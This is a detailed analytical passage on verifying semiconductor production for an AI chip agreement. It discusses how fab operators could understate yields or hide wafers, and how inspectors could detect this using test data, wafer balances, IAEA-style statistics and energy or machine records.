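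Two yield figures can be compared only if they use the same definition of a "good" die. In November 2026, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) reported a 70% yield for Intel's newest production process, 18A. The Chinese technology site 快科技 pointed out in *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70%* (2026) that Intel's chief executive had not specified what the 70% referred to. It could be functional yield (the share of dies that pass basic electrical and functional tests), parametric yield (the share that also meet limits on properties such as speed and power) or the share Intel can sell. The industry usually assumes functional yield.

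No test perfectly identifies which dies are good. *Economics*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, explains that an exact yield is hard for manufacturers to obtain, partly because their tests rely on fault models and miss some defects. Inspectors can only check whether the fab's count agrees with the result of a specified test.

Manufacturers also sell some partly working dies as lower-end products, as the hardware news site TechPowerUp notes, usually after switching off the faulty sections. If 5% of the example fab's gross dies fall into this group, that is 64,000 dies a month, eight times what a 1% understatement hides. A declaration that covers only fully working dies would omit them all and still contain no false entries. A declaration should therefore give the number of dies in each bin, including the bins for partly working chips.

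### Moving the limit

Yeh and Chen (2023), in *Multiple Retest Systems for Screening High‑Quality Chips*, model how the choice of test limit affects yield. In their example, the time a signal takes to pass through a chip averages 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), with a standard deviation of 100. The design allows up to 1,165 picoseconds, and 95% of chips meet that limit. But the tester's timing is inexact, so the manufacturer sets a stricter test limit to keep slow chips from reaching customers.

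With the limit at 1,082 picoseconds, 77.76% of chips pass, and about 300 per million of those are too slow. At 1,037 picoseconds, only ten per million passing chips are too slow, but the yield falls to 63.42%. Tightening the limit by about 4% rejects almost a fifth of the chips that passed at the looser limit.

A 1% understatement takes a much smaller change. In the same model, lowering the limit from 1,082 to 1,079 picoseconds reduces the number of passing chips by about 1%. The tester's timing error has a standard deviation of 40 picoseconds, so nobody could prove from any single chip that the limit had moved. The operator can then count the passing chips and report the total honestly. If the inspectors use the fab's test program, they will apply the same strict limit, find the same number of good dies and get a D close to zero.

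To prevent this, the agreement would have to fix the test program, the pass/fail limits and the test conditions, such as temperature and voltage. Fabs have legitimate reasons to change the limits, for example when a customer demands fewer faulty chips. When a fab does so, both sides could test the same wafers under the old and new limits and record how much the count changes. Inspectors should also ask for the measured values behind each pass or fail result, so that they can apply the agreed limits themselves.

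The rejected dies matter as much as the limits. In Yeh and Chen's first case, about 22% of chips fail, but more than three quarters of those failures meet the design limit. The model covers only speed, and many of the example fab's rejects would have defects that make them useless. But a government filling a secret data centre might accept chips that no customer would buy. The example fab honestly rejects 480,000 dies a month. If 5% of them were usable, that would be 24,000 chips, three times as many as a 1% understatement hides. Inspectors can safely exclude a reject from the count only once they know it has been destroyed, which requires checking scrap totals as well as individual wafers.

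### Retesting

Fabs routinely retest failed dies, because a dirty needle or poor contact can make a good die fail. *Systems and methods for reducing testing times on integrated circuit dies* (Chiu, Huo and Lee, 2009), a patent assigned to TSMC, describes the traditional procedure. Engineers find out how often each type of failure disappears on a second test, then retest only the types that disappear often enough, for example at least 25% of the time.

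That choice gives an operator another way to understate production. Suppose one failure type affects 2.5% of the example fab's gross dies, or 32,000 a month, and a quarter of them pass when retested. If the fab stops retesting this type, its count of good dies drops by 8,000 a month. The operator could defend the decision as saving testing time, because the recovery rate is right at the usual cut-off.

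Retesting too often inflates the count of good dies. A die close to the limit might have a 50% chance of passing any one test, and so an 87.5% chance of passing at least one of three. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Digging much deeper with unit retest*, an engineer at the chip-design software company Synopsys warns that many retests in effect widen the limits. The article deals mainly with packaged chips, for which each company decides how many retests to allow. If inspectors retested wafers more often than the fab did, they would count more good dies than the fab and might accuse an honest operator of understatement.

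Chang and Huang (2019), in *Intelligent Method for Retesting a Wafer*, give rare public figures for how much the procedure matters. The tester in their examples touches eight dies at once, each with its own set of needles, called a site. The table compares three ways of retesting failures: with the same sites as before, with the sites shifted by a fixed distance, or with the sites that had worked best. (Chang and Huang's company sells the last method.)

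| Condition of the needles | Yield at first pass | Same sites | Fixed shift | Best sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sites normal | 89.91% | 93.76% | 93.67% | 93.76% |
| Two poor sites, retested by better ones after the shift | 78.36% | 84.77% | 90.93% | 90.85% |
| Two poor sites, retested by each other after the shift | 84.26% | 89.39% | 89.39% | 92.99% |

The choice of method can change the yield by six percentage points when two sites are poor, but it hardly matters when every site works normally.

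### Is a 2% random error realistic?

The sample sizes for D are based on an assumed random error of 2%, or 0.8 of a die per wafer, in the difference between the fab's and the inspectors' counts. The error is this large if the two sides disagree about one die in 100, with errors equally likely in either direction. On a wafer with 64 dies, the difference then has a variance of 64 × 0.01, or 0.64, and a standard deviation of 0.8.

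Chang and Huang's normal case is compatible with this. The wafer had about 1,170 dies, and the final counts from the three methods differed by only one. This is weak support, because all three methods started from the same first pass and never rechecked the dies that had passed. Errors in opposite directions could also cancel in the totals. Chang and Huang's dies were also far smaller than AI dies, which may have many more contacts that can fail.

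The assumption fails if the two sides use different procedures. In the normal case, retesting raised the yield by 3.85 percentage points. For the example fab, an equal gain would be about 2.5 dies per wafer, or 6% of the good dies. If the fab retested and the inspectors did not, the inspectors would count too few good dies every time, and the difference would hide an understatement of 1% or even 5%.

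Poor needles would cause a similar problem. A gap of six percentage points in yield is almost four dies per wafer, and it acts as a systematic error because it persists until someone cleans or replaces the needles. The earlier detection floor assumed a systematic error of 0.5% of the good dies, or only about 0.3 of a percentage point of yield. Inspectors might achieve this with healthy needles, but not with two poor sites out of eight.

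Such problems are common enough to plan for. In Chang and Huang's production data, 17.4% of wafers needed an additional retest under the traditional procedure and 5.67% under the new one. Inspectors should check each site's yield separately and repeat the measurement if one is unusually low. The low site is easy to spot in one of Chang and Huang's examples, where it passes 37% of its dies while most others pass about 90%.

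The inspectors' test can also damage the dies. Too much force on the needles can harm the circuitry under the contacts, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Because the inspectors test after the fab does, any damage lowers their count and helps hide an understatement. If the second test ruined one good die in 100, it would completely hide a 1% understatement. The inspectors could measure this damage by testing some wafers twice themselves.

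### Testing only the rejects

With a map of each wafer's good and bad dies, inspectors can limit their testing to the declared rejects, about 24 per wafer, because an operator hides a good die by recording it as bad.

If the two sides honestly disagree about one die in 100, half of these disagreements are dies that the fab rejects and the inspectors pass, an average of 0.32 such dies per wafer. A 1% understatement adds another 0.4 per wafer. On these assumptions, inspectors would need about 33 wafers to have a 95% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% false-alarm rate. They would test about 800 dies, compared with 2,816 for the 44 complete wafers that D requires.

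Testing only the rejects saves work, but every honest error then counts against the fab, whereas errors in opposite directions cancel when inspectors test all 64 dies. Inspectors therefore need to know how many honest errors to expect. If the real rate of disagreement were 2.25% instead of 1%, an honest fab would average 0.72 working dies among each wafer's rejects, the same number that inspectors assuming 1% would expect from the falsifying fab. In Chang and Huang's normal case, 45 of the 118 dies that failed the first pass later passed, so the expected number depends heavily on how thoroughly the fab has already retested its rejects. Testing only rejects is better suited to quick screening than to supporting an accusation.

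### What yield models can explain away

Inspectors might hope to check a declared yield against theory. The simplest model assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer independently and at random. If there are D0 defects per unit area and a die has area A, the average die has A × D0 defects, and the probability that it has none is

Y = exp(−A × D0)

Under the Poisson model, the example fab's yield of 62.5% on dies with an area (A) of 8 square centimetres requires A × D0 to be 0.470, so the defect density (D0) is 0.0588 defects per square centimetre. If the operator declares a yield of 61.25%, or 39.2 good dies per wafer instead of 40, this 2% understatement hides 16,000 dies a month. To make the declared yield fit the model, the operator only needs to claim a defect density of 0.0613 (A × D0 = 0.490), which is 4.3% higher than the true value.

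Large dies make it easy to pass off good chips as defective. By contrast, a 10-square-millimetre smart-card chip would have a yield of 99.4% at the same defect density, and an operator would have to claim more than four times as many defects to hide 2% of the good chips.

The example fab has a lower defect density than most. TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process finally running smoothly* gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.2 defects per square centimetre for mature processes. At 0.1, the Poisson model predicts a yield of only 45% for an 800 square millimetre die, though a real fab might still reach 62.5% by counting partly disabled chips as good. But at that density the operator could hide an understatement even more easily, because claiming 2.5% more defects would account for a 2% understatement.

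Real defects also tend to cluster. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* explains how modellers allow for this by letting the expected number of faults per chip vary at random. With a common choice for that variation, the yield becomes

Y = (1 + A × D0/a)^(−a)

where a smaller a means stronger clustering. This is the negative binomial model. For the same average number of defects it predicts a higher yield than the Poisson model, because many defects fall on dies that are already bad. Baas suggests a value of about 3 for a. The example fab's true yield then corresponds to a defect density of 0.0636, and the operator has to claim 4.7% more to declare 61.25%. It could also leave the density alone and claim that defects cluster less, with an a of about 6.6. The extra parameter helps engineers fit real data, but it also gives an operator another number to adjust.

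A yield model can expose only grossly false declarations, even if inspectors try to measure the defect density independently using a smaller chip made on the same production line. For a 100 mm² die, the Poisson model predicts a yield of 94.3% at the true density and 94.1% at the claimed one. Telling these apart with 5% false alarms and 95% detection would take about 160 wafers even if defects were perfectly independent, and both chip designs would have to be equally sensitive to defects. By comparison, 11 paired wafers of the large chip are enough to detect a 2% understatement if there is no systematic error.

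HotHardware's *Intel's Alleged 18A Chip Manufacturing Struggles* gives an example of how little we can infer from defect density about the share of chips fit for sale. Intel said in 2024 that 18A had fewer than 0.4 defects per square centimetre, which implied fairly healthy yields for small chips. Reuters later reported, citing anonymous sources, that only a small percentage of one 18A product was fit for sale. Both claims could be true, because a chip without a defect can still be too slow or use too much power.

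### How much honest yields vary

If dies failed independently and each had a 62.5% chance of being good, the number of good dies per wafer would have a standard deviation of 3.9. The example fab's standard deviation of 6 allows for clustered failures and differences between wafers. A 2% understatement lowers the declared average by 0.8 of a die, which is small compared with either standard deviation.

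Public data on yield variation are scarce, particularly for differences between lots. Chang and Huang list three wafers, apparently from three lots, with first-test yields of 89.8%, 94.0% and 97.8%. After retesting, all three were between 98.0% and 98.3%, so nearly all the apparent variation came from the test, not the wafers. However, each wafer carried thousands of small dies, and yields of large AI dies would vary more.

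Yields on new processes are much less steady. Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO recognizes its 18A node for external customers* describes 18A yields in early 2025 as low and unpredictable, and reports that Intel was still admitting to variability in 2026. In July 2026, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) covered a note in which an analyst said Intel had fixed the uneven yields between wafers.

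Yields also change from month to month. Intel's chief executive said 18A yields were improving by 7% to 8% a month, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026). At that rate, yield rises 1% in about four days. An operator could hide 1% of its good dies by reporting each improvement four days late, and the declared figures would still rise smoothly. On a mature production line, where yields change more slowly, inspectors would have a somewhat better chance of noticing the drop when an understatement begins.

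Paired measurements avoid this difficulty, whereas looking for anomalies in the declared yields alone would mainly help against clumsy falsification.

Even companies can apparently struggle to verify their own yields. TechPowerUp (2022) reported allegations that current and former Samsung employees had falsified yield figures for several advanced processes to get them approved for production. The allegations emerged after Samsung observed lower yields than it expected. The alleged falsification overstated yields, so a shortage of chips revealed it. An operator who understates yields has a surplus instead, which customers have no reason to report because they never ordered the extra chips.

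### Identifiers in each die

Many chips carry an electronic chip ID (ECID), a number stored permanently in the silicon. According to nacicankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, it typically encodes the lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. The manufacturer writes it at wafer test by blowing tiny fuses, and an inspector can later read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. Someone could corrupt the number by blowing more fuses, but changing it to a chosen value would require rebuilding part of the circuit.

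An ECID lets inspectors trace a packaged chip to one entry in the fab's records. If the chip works but the records list its die as a failure, that single chip is strong evidence of a false declaration, and measurement error is much less of a concern than in a test on D. The operator might say that the die passed a later retest, so the agreement should require the fab to record every change to a die's pass/fail result.

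Such a chip would be hard to find because an operator would send the 8,000 hidden dies to an undeclared site. ECIDs would therefore be most useful when inspectors discover a secret data centre or customs officers seize a shipment. If the hidden dies were instead mixed at random with the month's other good ones, inspectors who read the ECIDs of 299 chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

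An operator could also leave the fuses on hidden dies blank, or give each one a declared die's number. A working AI chip without a number would itself be suspicious, and inspectors would find a duplicate if they read both chips. Neither trick would affect the tests on whole wafers, where a die's position identifies it.

nacicankaya proposes that TSMC protect its records with a cryptographic commitment. The company would compute a short fingerprint of the whole list of IDs and publish only that. Nobody could reconstruct the list from the fingerprint, but any later change to the list would produce a different one. This would prevent an operator from rewriting its records once a dispute begins. It would not make a false record true, and nacicankaya acknowledges that the original list could be fraudulent, although the post considers this scenario rather contrived. In a fab that understates its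 output, it is the central problem.

### Keeping yields secret

A commitment could be more useful for the inspections described here. The fab could fix its figures by publishing a fingerprint of all 20,000 before the inspectors choose their wafers, then reveal only the figures for the 44 they pick.

Fabs would care about keeping yields confidential because yields reveal their costs and how well their processes work. When the United States offered subsidies under the CHIPS Act, its 2022 law to support domestic chipmaking, it asked applicants for their capacity, utilisation, expected wafer yields and initial prices. South Korean chipmakers considered this a threat to their trade secrets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Korean Chipmakers Say CHIPS Act Requirements Unacceptable*. Asia Business Daily's *Even the Profit Calculation Excel File is Different* also identified the expected yields of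 specific facilities as possible business secrets.

The US government offered some protection for the data it requested from chip companies applying for funding. Guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, notes that freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets from disclosure, but also that the government may pass applicants' data to other agencies. The funding law requires coordination with the Department of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, among others. Companies objected to giving their expected yields to a friendly government that was offering them money. A chip inspectorate would want the actual yield of each wafer, and might employ citizens of rival countries.

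Revealing only a sample gives the fab limited protection. Inspectors could estimate its yield to within about 5% from the average of 44 wafers, and they could calculate it anyway by dividing good dies by gross dies in the declared totals. Sampling does protect details that could help a competitor diagnose the process, such as which wafers did badly and where their defects are.

A simple fingerprint also doesn't prove that all 20,000 wafer figures add up to the declared total, even if the 44 revealed figures are all correct. The operator could commit to true figures for every wafer and then declare a total that is 8,000 dies too low. The revealed sample would not expose this, because its average has a standard error of more than 2%. Someone has to see all the figures and add them up, or the fab has to use a more elaborate cryptographic proof that the sum is right. The neutral verification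 authority that Ilhan and colleagues propose could do the addition and pass on only the result, if both the fab and the other governments trust it.

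## Wafer outs: production that no sample of declared wafers can reveal

Inspectors normally choose the wafers they test from the fab's own list. Instead of falsifying the number of good dies, an operator could leave 200 finished wafers a month off that list and keep the same 8,000 good dies. If the other 19,800 wafers all matched their declarations, pass-fail checks would find no defects and D would vary around zero, even if inspectors tested every listed wafer.

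Inspectors cannot find a hidden wafer by measuring declared ones, whereas they can still measure a declared container after someone removes plutonium from it. They therefore need other evidence that the fab made the wafer. The most direct evidence is the number of wafers that entered the fab.

### The wafer balance

Every wafer that enters a fab either leaves as a finished wafer, becomes scrap or is still in process. Over any month, therefore,

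opening work in progress + starts − outs − scrap − closing work in progress = 0

Nuclear facilities draw up the same balance in kilograms and call the remainder material unaccounted for, or MUF. In a plant that handles powders or liquids, MUF is rarely zero even if the operator is honest, because every entry contains measurement error. The IAEA's glossary gives an expected error of 0.3% for a plant that makes uranium fuel and 1% for one that reprocesses plutonium. With an error of 0.3% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the smallest loss that inspectors could detect 95% of the time is about 1%.

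The glossary sets a stricter standard for places where all the material stays in separate items, such as most reactors. MUF should be zero there, and any other value points to a problem, such as an accounting mistake, that someone should investigate. Wafers are also separate items, so an honest fab's balance should close exactly, and even one missing wafer needs an explanation. Manufacturers usually engrave a number on each wafer, so an honest operator should be able to identify the missing one.

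The table shows illustrative balances for the example fab, assuming that each wafer spends three months in process and that the fab actually scraps 400 wafers a month. In every column except the first, the operator keeps 200 finished wafers a month.

| | Honest | Only outs understated | Scrap overstated | Closing stock overstated | Wafers never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening work in progress | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 59,400 |
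| Starts | 20,400 | 20,400 | 20,400 | 20,400 | 20,200 |
| Outs | 20,000 | 19,800 | 19,800 | 19,800 | 19,800 |
| Scrap | 400 | 400 | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Closing work in progress | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,200 | 59,400 |
| Balance | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An operator who understates outs and changes nothing else leaves a gap of 200 wafers. To close it, the operator needs a second false entry, which inspectors can look for even though they can't find the wafers. The last column shows the version that is hardest to detect, in which the operator keeps the wafers out of the records from the day they enter the fab.

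Work in progress is hard to verify because there is so much of it. The example fab has 2,400 lots in process at any time. It would have twice as many if each wafer took six months, which is within the range Ehm, Ismail and colleagues (2024) give for semiconductor production. The fab also runs day and night, so inspectors can't stop it for a count.

Near-real-time accountancy, an IAEA method for plants that process a lot of material, would suit a fab. The operator keeps a running record of every item and makes it available to inspectors almost immediately. Fabs already use software to track their lots. Inspectors could demand a snapshot of these records at a time they chose, then go straight to where the records place particular lots.

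The wafer balance reveals how much a fab produces but not its yield, so operators may object to it less than to a declaration for every wafer. The IAEA's rules also let a state ask for a separate balance area around a commercially sensitive process step. In a fab, inspectors could count the wafers entering and leaving such a step without seeing what happens inside.

### Scrap, stock and test wafers

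The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries that an operator can adjust to give MUF any desired value. Its examples include discards, transfers to waste and corrections to earlier declarations. These entries are dangerous only if inspectors don't verify them.

In a fab, scrap is the obvious figure to adjust. To hide 200 wafers, the operator in the example has to declare 600 scrapped wafers instead of 400, which raises the scrap rate from 2% of starts to 2.9%. Inspectors could hardly call either rate implausible. If the operator has overstated scrap from the beginning, inspectors won't see the rate rise either.

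Inspectors can check the scrap figure only if the fab keeps its scrap. They can easily count whole wafers and weigh broken ones. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so 600 of them weigh 77 kg and 400 weigh 51 kg. A rough measurement would reveal that difference if its error were small enough. For nuclear material, the IAEA's glossary lists expected measurement errors of 4% for separate scrap stores and 25% for waste stores. With a 4% error on 600 wafers, inspectors could reliably detect about 80 missing wafers, but with a 25% error, nearly 500 would have to be missing.

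Weight alone doesn't show that the pieces came from the wafers in the records. An operator could smash 200 blank wafers, which cost little compared with finished ones, and add them to the bin. Inspectors should look for the engraved numbers and check that the pieces have the circuit layers expected at the stage where the fab says it scrapped them. An operator could still put cheap wafers through the first few steps before breaking them, but would then have to account for the extra starts.

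Overstating the closing stock works for only a short time. The 200 wafers the operator adds to the January count are still in the records in February, when the operator has to add another 200. After a year, the records contain 2,400 wafers that don't exist, or 96 full lots. After the first month, inspectors who look for randomly chosen lots from the list would have to check 753 to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the eight that don't exist. After a year, they would have to check only 77. The operator could gradually remove the false stock from the records by declaring it as scrap, but would then have to show inspectors the scrapped wafers.

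Test wafers are probably the most convenient category for an operator to adjust when hiding production. Fabs run these wafers, which carry no saleable chips, through their machines to check that the machines work properly. They often strip and reuse the wafers, so the same one can enter the process several times, and many leave the site to be cleaned and polished by outside firms. An operator could label good production wafers as test wafers and send them out with the rest.

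A quick look would expose a production wafer disguised as a test wafer, because a finished wafer carries a complete grid of dies. Suppose the fab sends out 5,000 test wafers a month and 200 of them are really finished production wafers. Inspectors who look at 75 chosen at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the operator instead records 200 test wafers that don't exist and takes the production wafers out another way, the polishing firm will have received 200 fewer wafers than the fab says it sent.

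### Wafers missing from every record

The operator can avoid all these false entries by never recording the wafers. The IAEA's 1982 manual describes the equivalent problem in a nuclear plant. If an operator removes material before offering it for inspection, neither MUF nor D changes, because the plant's balance never included that material. The manual concludes that complete protection requires other comparisons, such as shipper-receiver differences.

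These compare what one site reports sending with what the next site measures on arrival, as in the earlier example of the 22 uranium cylinders. The IAEA also matches shipment records with receipt records and reports the results to states twice a year.

For a fab, inspectors would compare the supplier's deliveries of blank wafers with the fab's declared receipts. In the example, the supplier would have delivered 200 more wafers a month than the fab declares receiving. The supplier and the fab both count whole wafers, so the comparison should have no measurement error. Inspectors would also need to check the stock of blank wafers against receipts and use, because the operator could record the deliveries correctly and then claim that the extra 200 wafers are still in the storeroom.

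This check depends on an honest supplier. A government that wants to hide chips could have a domestic wafer maker falsify its sales records, or build up a stock of blank wafers before the agreement takes effect. Hiding 200 wafers a month for a year takes only 2,400 blanks, which fit in 96 shipping boxes of 25.

Nuclear safeguards have a similar gap at the start of the supply chain. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the standard safeguards agreements don't require accounts from uranium mines and mills, so the IAEA can't assume it knows about all the uranium a state produces. Later agreements let inspectors visit these sites but still don't require detailed accounts.

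The gap matters because states that cheated mostly kept their activity out of the accounts. Baker found no attempt to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these agreements, but inspectors repeatedly failed to detect facilities that states had never declared. In three of the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities, it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. Unlike a secret reactor, an unrecorded wafer has to spend months in a building that inspectors can enter.

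Inspectors can take advantage of this by picking lots in the fab and looking for them on the list, rather than the other way round. In the last column of the table, 600 unrecorded wafers are in process at any time. If they travel in 24 lots of their own among the 2,400 in the building, inspectors who check 282 lots have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A full count would find 600 more wafers than declared, even though the declared balance closes.

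The operator could respond by giving each hidden lot the same number as a declared one. Inspectors who found either lot would see a number on the declared list, and would notice the fraud only if they found both. With 282 random checks, the chance of finding both lots in at least one of the 24 pairs is about 28%. To expose duplicates, inspectors need to count every lot in the building at a single moment, or be able to look up whether any number they read also appears somewhere else. Cameras or sensors on the transport system might make this possible if the operator doesn't control their data.

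Inspectors could also continuously monitor the fab's perimeter and gates, a method Baker lists for nuclear arms control. The monitoring would have to be extremely thorough, because a goal quantity of 10,000 good dies corresponds to 250 finished wafers, which fit into ten boxes. Many more boxes than that leave legitimately every day, and an operator has a year to get the ten past the inspectors.

### Fabs connected to other fabs

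A balance also needs a clear boundary. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two fabs of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC joined by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. They are effectively one fab for production purposes, but US export controls treat them as separate. One is on a US trade blacklist and works on advanced chips, while the other may import equipment because it supposedly runs only older processes.

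Patel and colleagues are concerned about access to equipment, but the same arrangement could defeat a production count. Suppose an agreement covered only the building that makes advanced chips. The operator could start wafers there, send them over the bridge before the last steps and finish them next door. Those wafers would never appear in the first building's outs, and if its records showed them as transfers, its wafer balance would still close.

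Inspectors can treat the bridge as a border and compare the wafers that leave one building with those that arrive in the other, or they can calculate a single balance for both buildings. The IAEA's rules let it combine several balance areas if this meets its verification requirements. For a fab, the single balance is safer because nobody has to monitor the bridge, but it requires full access to the second building. The operator might object that the second building makes only older chips and so falls outside the agreement.

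Wafers can also move between fabs that no bridge connects. Patel and colleagues describe a company that was building its cleanroom across the street from an advanced chipmaker on the US blacklist, and they recommend that export controls treat Chinese fabs as interchangeable. An inspectorate that took the same view would have to balance the wafers of the whole country, including those at fabs that make no AI chips. That balance would be much larger, but it would still count whole objects, so the error would not automatically grow with the number of wafers.

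### Combining the balance with the inspectors' measurements

An operator can hide part of a loss with false entries and leave the rest unexplained. The IAEA's manual combines both parts in the statistic MUF − D. Here D follows the IAEA's order, declared minus measured, and each difference takes the sign its entry has in the balance. Subtracting D therefore replaces the operator's figures with the inspectors' own, so MUF − D is the inspectors' estimate of what is missing.

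In one of the manual's examples, which ignores measurement error, a plant is missing 100 units. The operator overstates shipments by 20 units and the closing stock by 30. MUF is then 50 and D is −50, so MUF − D is 100. The result would be the same for any other split, if inspectors can verify every entry. Where they have measured nothing, the IAEA uses the operator's figure. If nobody checks a fab's scrap, a false scrap entry therefore goes uncorrected into the inspectors' estimate.

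With real measurements, MUF − D has another advantage, which is that much of the operator's error cancels because MUF and D both contain it. In the manual's uranium fuel plant, the standard deviation is 212 kg for MUF and 293 kg for D, but only 202 kg for MUF − D.

This makes cheating harder. The 7% chance of escape given earlier for this plant assumes that inspectors test MUF − D. If they test D and MUF separately, an operator using the best strategy escapes detection 9.5% of the time. In the manual's mixed-oxide plant, the chance of escape is 59% with the MUF − D test and 77% with separate tests.

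Goldman and Beedgen (1982), in *The Use of (D,MUF) and Maximum-Likelihood Methods for Detecting Falsification and Diversion*, tried another way of combining the evidence. In their model, the operator and the inspectors each draw up a balance. If d is the true loss and f is the part that the operator hides by falsifying data, then

operator's balance = d − f + operator's error

inspectors' balance = d + inspectors' error

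The separate tests raise an alarm if either the operator's balance or the difference between the two balances is too large. A likelihood-ratio test instead measures how much better the two results fit some combination of loss and falsification than they fit a plant with neither. For independent, normally distributed errors, it divides each balance by its standard deviation and adds the squares. It then subtracts the part of this sum that no positive loss or falsification can explain, and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large.

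Suppose both errors have a standard deviation of 1 kg, and the operator's balance shows 1 kg missing while the inspectors' shows 3 kg. The operator's balance is one standard deviation from zero. The 2 kg difference between the balances is only 1.4 standard deviations, because it contains both errors. Neither separate test raises an alarm, but the likelihood-ratio test does, because a loss of 3 kg with 2 kg falsified fits the data perfectly, and an honest plant would rarely produce such data. The sum of squares is 10, above the threshold of about 4.4.

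The table gives Goldman and Beedgen's detection probabilities for a loss of three times the operator's standard deviation, with a false alarm probability of 5%.

| Part of the loss hidden by falsification | Equal errors: separate tests | Equal errors: likelihood ratio | Inspectors' error four times as large: separate tests | Inspectors' error four times as large: likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
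| None | 85% | 99% | 74% | 83% |
| One third | 53% | 94% | 39% | 53% |
| Two thirds | 38% | 88% | 18% | 24% |
| All | 62% | 85% | 16% | 13% |

With equal errors, the likelihood-ratio test is much better than the separate tests, especially against an operator who falsifies only part of the loss. Its advantage shrinks when the inspectors' measurements are poor, and in the bottom row it does slightly worse.

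That row applies to wafers. An honest wafer balance closes exactly, so an operator can't leave a third of the loss unexplained and attribute it to measurement error. The operator has to falsify the whole amount, so the declared balance is always zero. Only the inspectors' own balance contains useful evidence, and combining it with the declared balance adds nothing. If inspectors can count every entry, they don't need statistics either.

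Inspectors need statistics again when they have to estimate an entry. If their own balance had a standard deviation of 60 wafers, or 0.3% of monthly output, they could detect the 200 hidden wafers about 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. The likelihood-ratio test could be more useful for a balance of good dies between the fab and the packaging plant, because both plants' counts would contain errors and the operator could again hide part of the loss within those errors.

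### Estimating output from electricity, chemicals and machine logs

Making a wafer takes electricity, chemicals and machine time whether or not the fab records the wafer. Inspectors could use a month's declared output to estimate how much the fab should have consumed, then compare the estimate with meter readings and delivery records. This is a variables test in which the whole month counts as one measurement.

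If the method predicts a month's output with a standard deviation of 3%, one month of data is enough to reliably detect only understatements of about 10% (3.29 standard deviations) or more. Detecting a 2% understatement takes 25 months of data, provided that the errors are independent from month to month.

Published prediction errors are scarce, but one is close to this assumption. Minitab's *Data Analysis Sparks New Electricity Consumption Forecasting Method* describes how a semiconductor plant in Thailand used three years of data to compare seven ways of forecasting its electricity use six months ahead. The most accurate method accounted for how many machines the plant needed, how long they stood idle and how much power they drew in each state. Its forecasts were off by an average of 2.48%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.1% if the errors follow a bell curve.

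However, the plant was predicting electricity use from the use of its machines, while inspectors need to infer output from electricity use. Ehm and colleagues note that cleanrooms run continuously and use the largest share of a fab's energy, so electricity use is not proportional to output. Suppose 60% of the example fab's consumption stays the same however many wafers it makes. A 1% rise in output then raises consumption by only 0.4%, and a 3% error in predicting electricity use becomes a 7.5% error in estimating output. The table shows how long inspectors would need in each case, again for 95% detection and 5% false alarms.

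| Understatement of wafer outs | Months needed, 3% error in output | Months needed, 7.5% error in output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 7 |
| 5% | 4 | 25 |
| 2% | 25 | 153 |
| 1% | 98 | 609 |

At the larger error, inspectors would need more than 50 years to detect the 200 hidden wafers a month. The Thai forecasts also relied on the plant's own knowledge of its machines. Inspectors would have to get that information from the operator, who could report more idle time or less efficient equipment to explain the extra electricity.

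Comparing fabs with each other is unlikely to reveal such small differences. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, studied 14 fabs in countries including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, and had to introduce a common measure, kilowatt-hours per unit of wafer area processed, to compare them. The industry surveys behind *Fab Energy Analysis* recorded each fab's annual production, energy use, age, location, wafer size and average number of mask layers (patterned layers on each wafer). A fab that makes more complicated chips can use more energy per wafer without hiding anything. Inspectors would need a separate baseline for each fab, and an operator who hid wafers from the start would distort that baseline.

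Meters on individual machines might be more informative than the main electricity meter. *Exploit the Value of Production Data to Discover Opportunities for Saving Power* estimates the electricity that groups of machines use for each step a wafer passes through, from 19 factors that include lot size, processing time and the share of time the machines are available. The estimate excludes the building's constant load, but it relies on many figures that the operator could adjust.

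Machine logs could come much closer to a count. Suppose each wafer passes through the lithography machines 80 times. The example fab then needs 1.6 million passes a month for its true output, including 16,000 for the 200 hidden wafers. The logged total also includes passes for test wafers and repeated passes after a faulty print. If inspectors could predict these extra passes to within 0.5% of the total, they could detect an understatement of about 1.6% from one month's log, or 1% from three months' logs. They would need counters that the operator can't reset, because an operator who leaves wafers out of the production records can also delete them from an ordinary log.

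Inspectors could check chemical deliveries with the supplier, as with blank wafers. But a fab buys chemicals in bulk, stores them and changes its recipes, so one month's deliveries may be a poor guide to that month's output. Inspectors would need to measure the stocks and compare consumption over longer periods.

As with test instruments, combining several measures helps if their errors are independent. Three independent estimates, each with a 3% error, would cut the time needed to detect a 2% understatement from 25 months to nine. In practice, the measures would share many of their errors. A switch to a chip with more layers increases the use of electricity, chemicals and machine time together, and the resulting error doesn't average out because it recurs every month until the fab switches again.

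Indirect measures are therefore better at finding a hidden production line than a few hidden lots. If a fab left 2,000 wafers a month out of its records, a method with a 3% error would probably reveal the omission within a month, even if the records for every declared wafer were correct and the wafer supplier were colluding. The operator could still blame the discrepancy on inefficient machines. Inspectors could settle the question by counting the wafers in the building, which would hold about 6,000 more than the records show.
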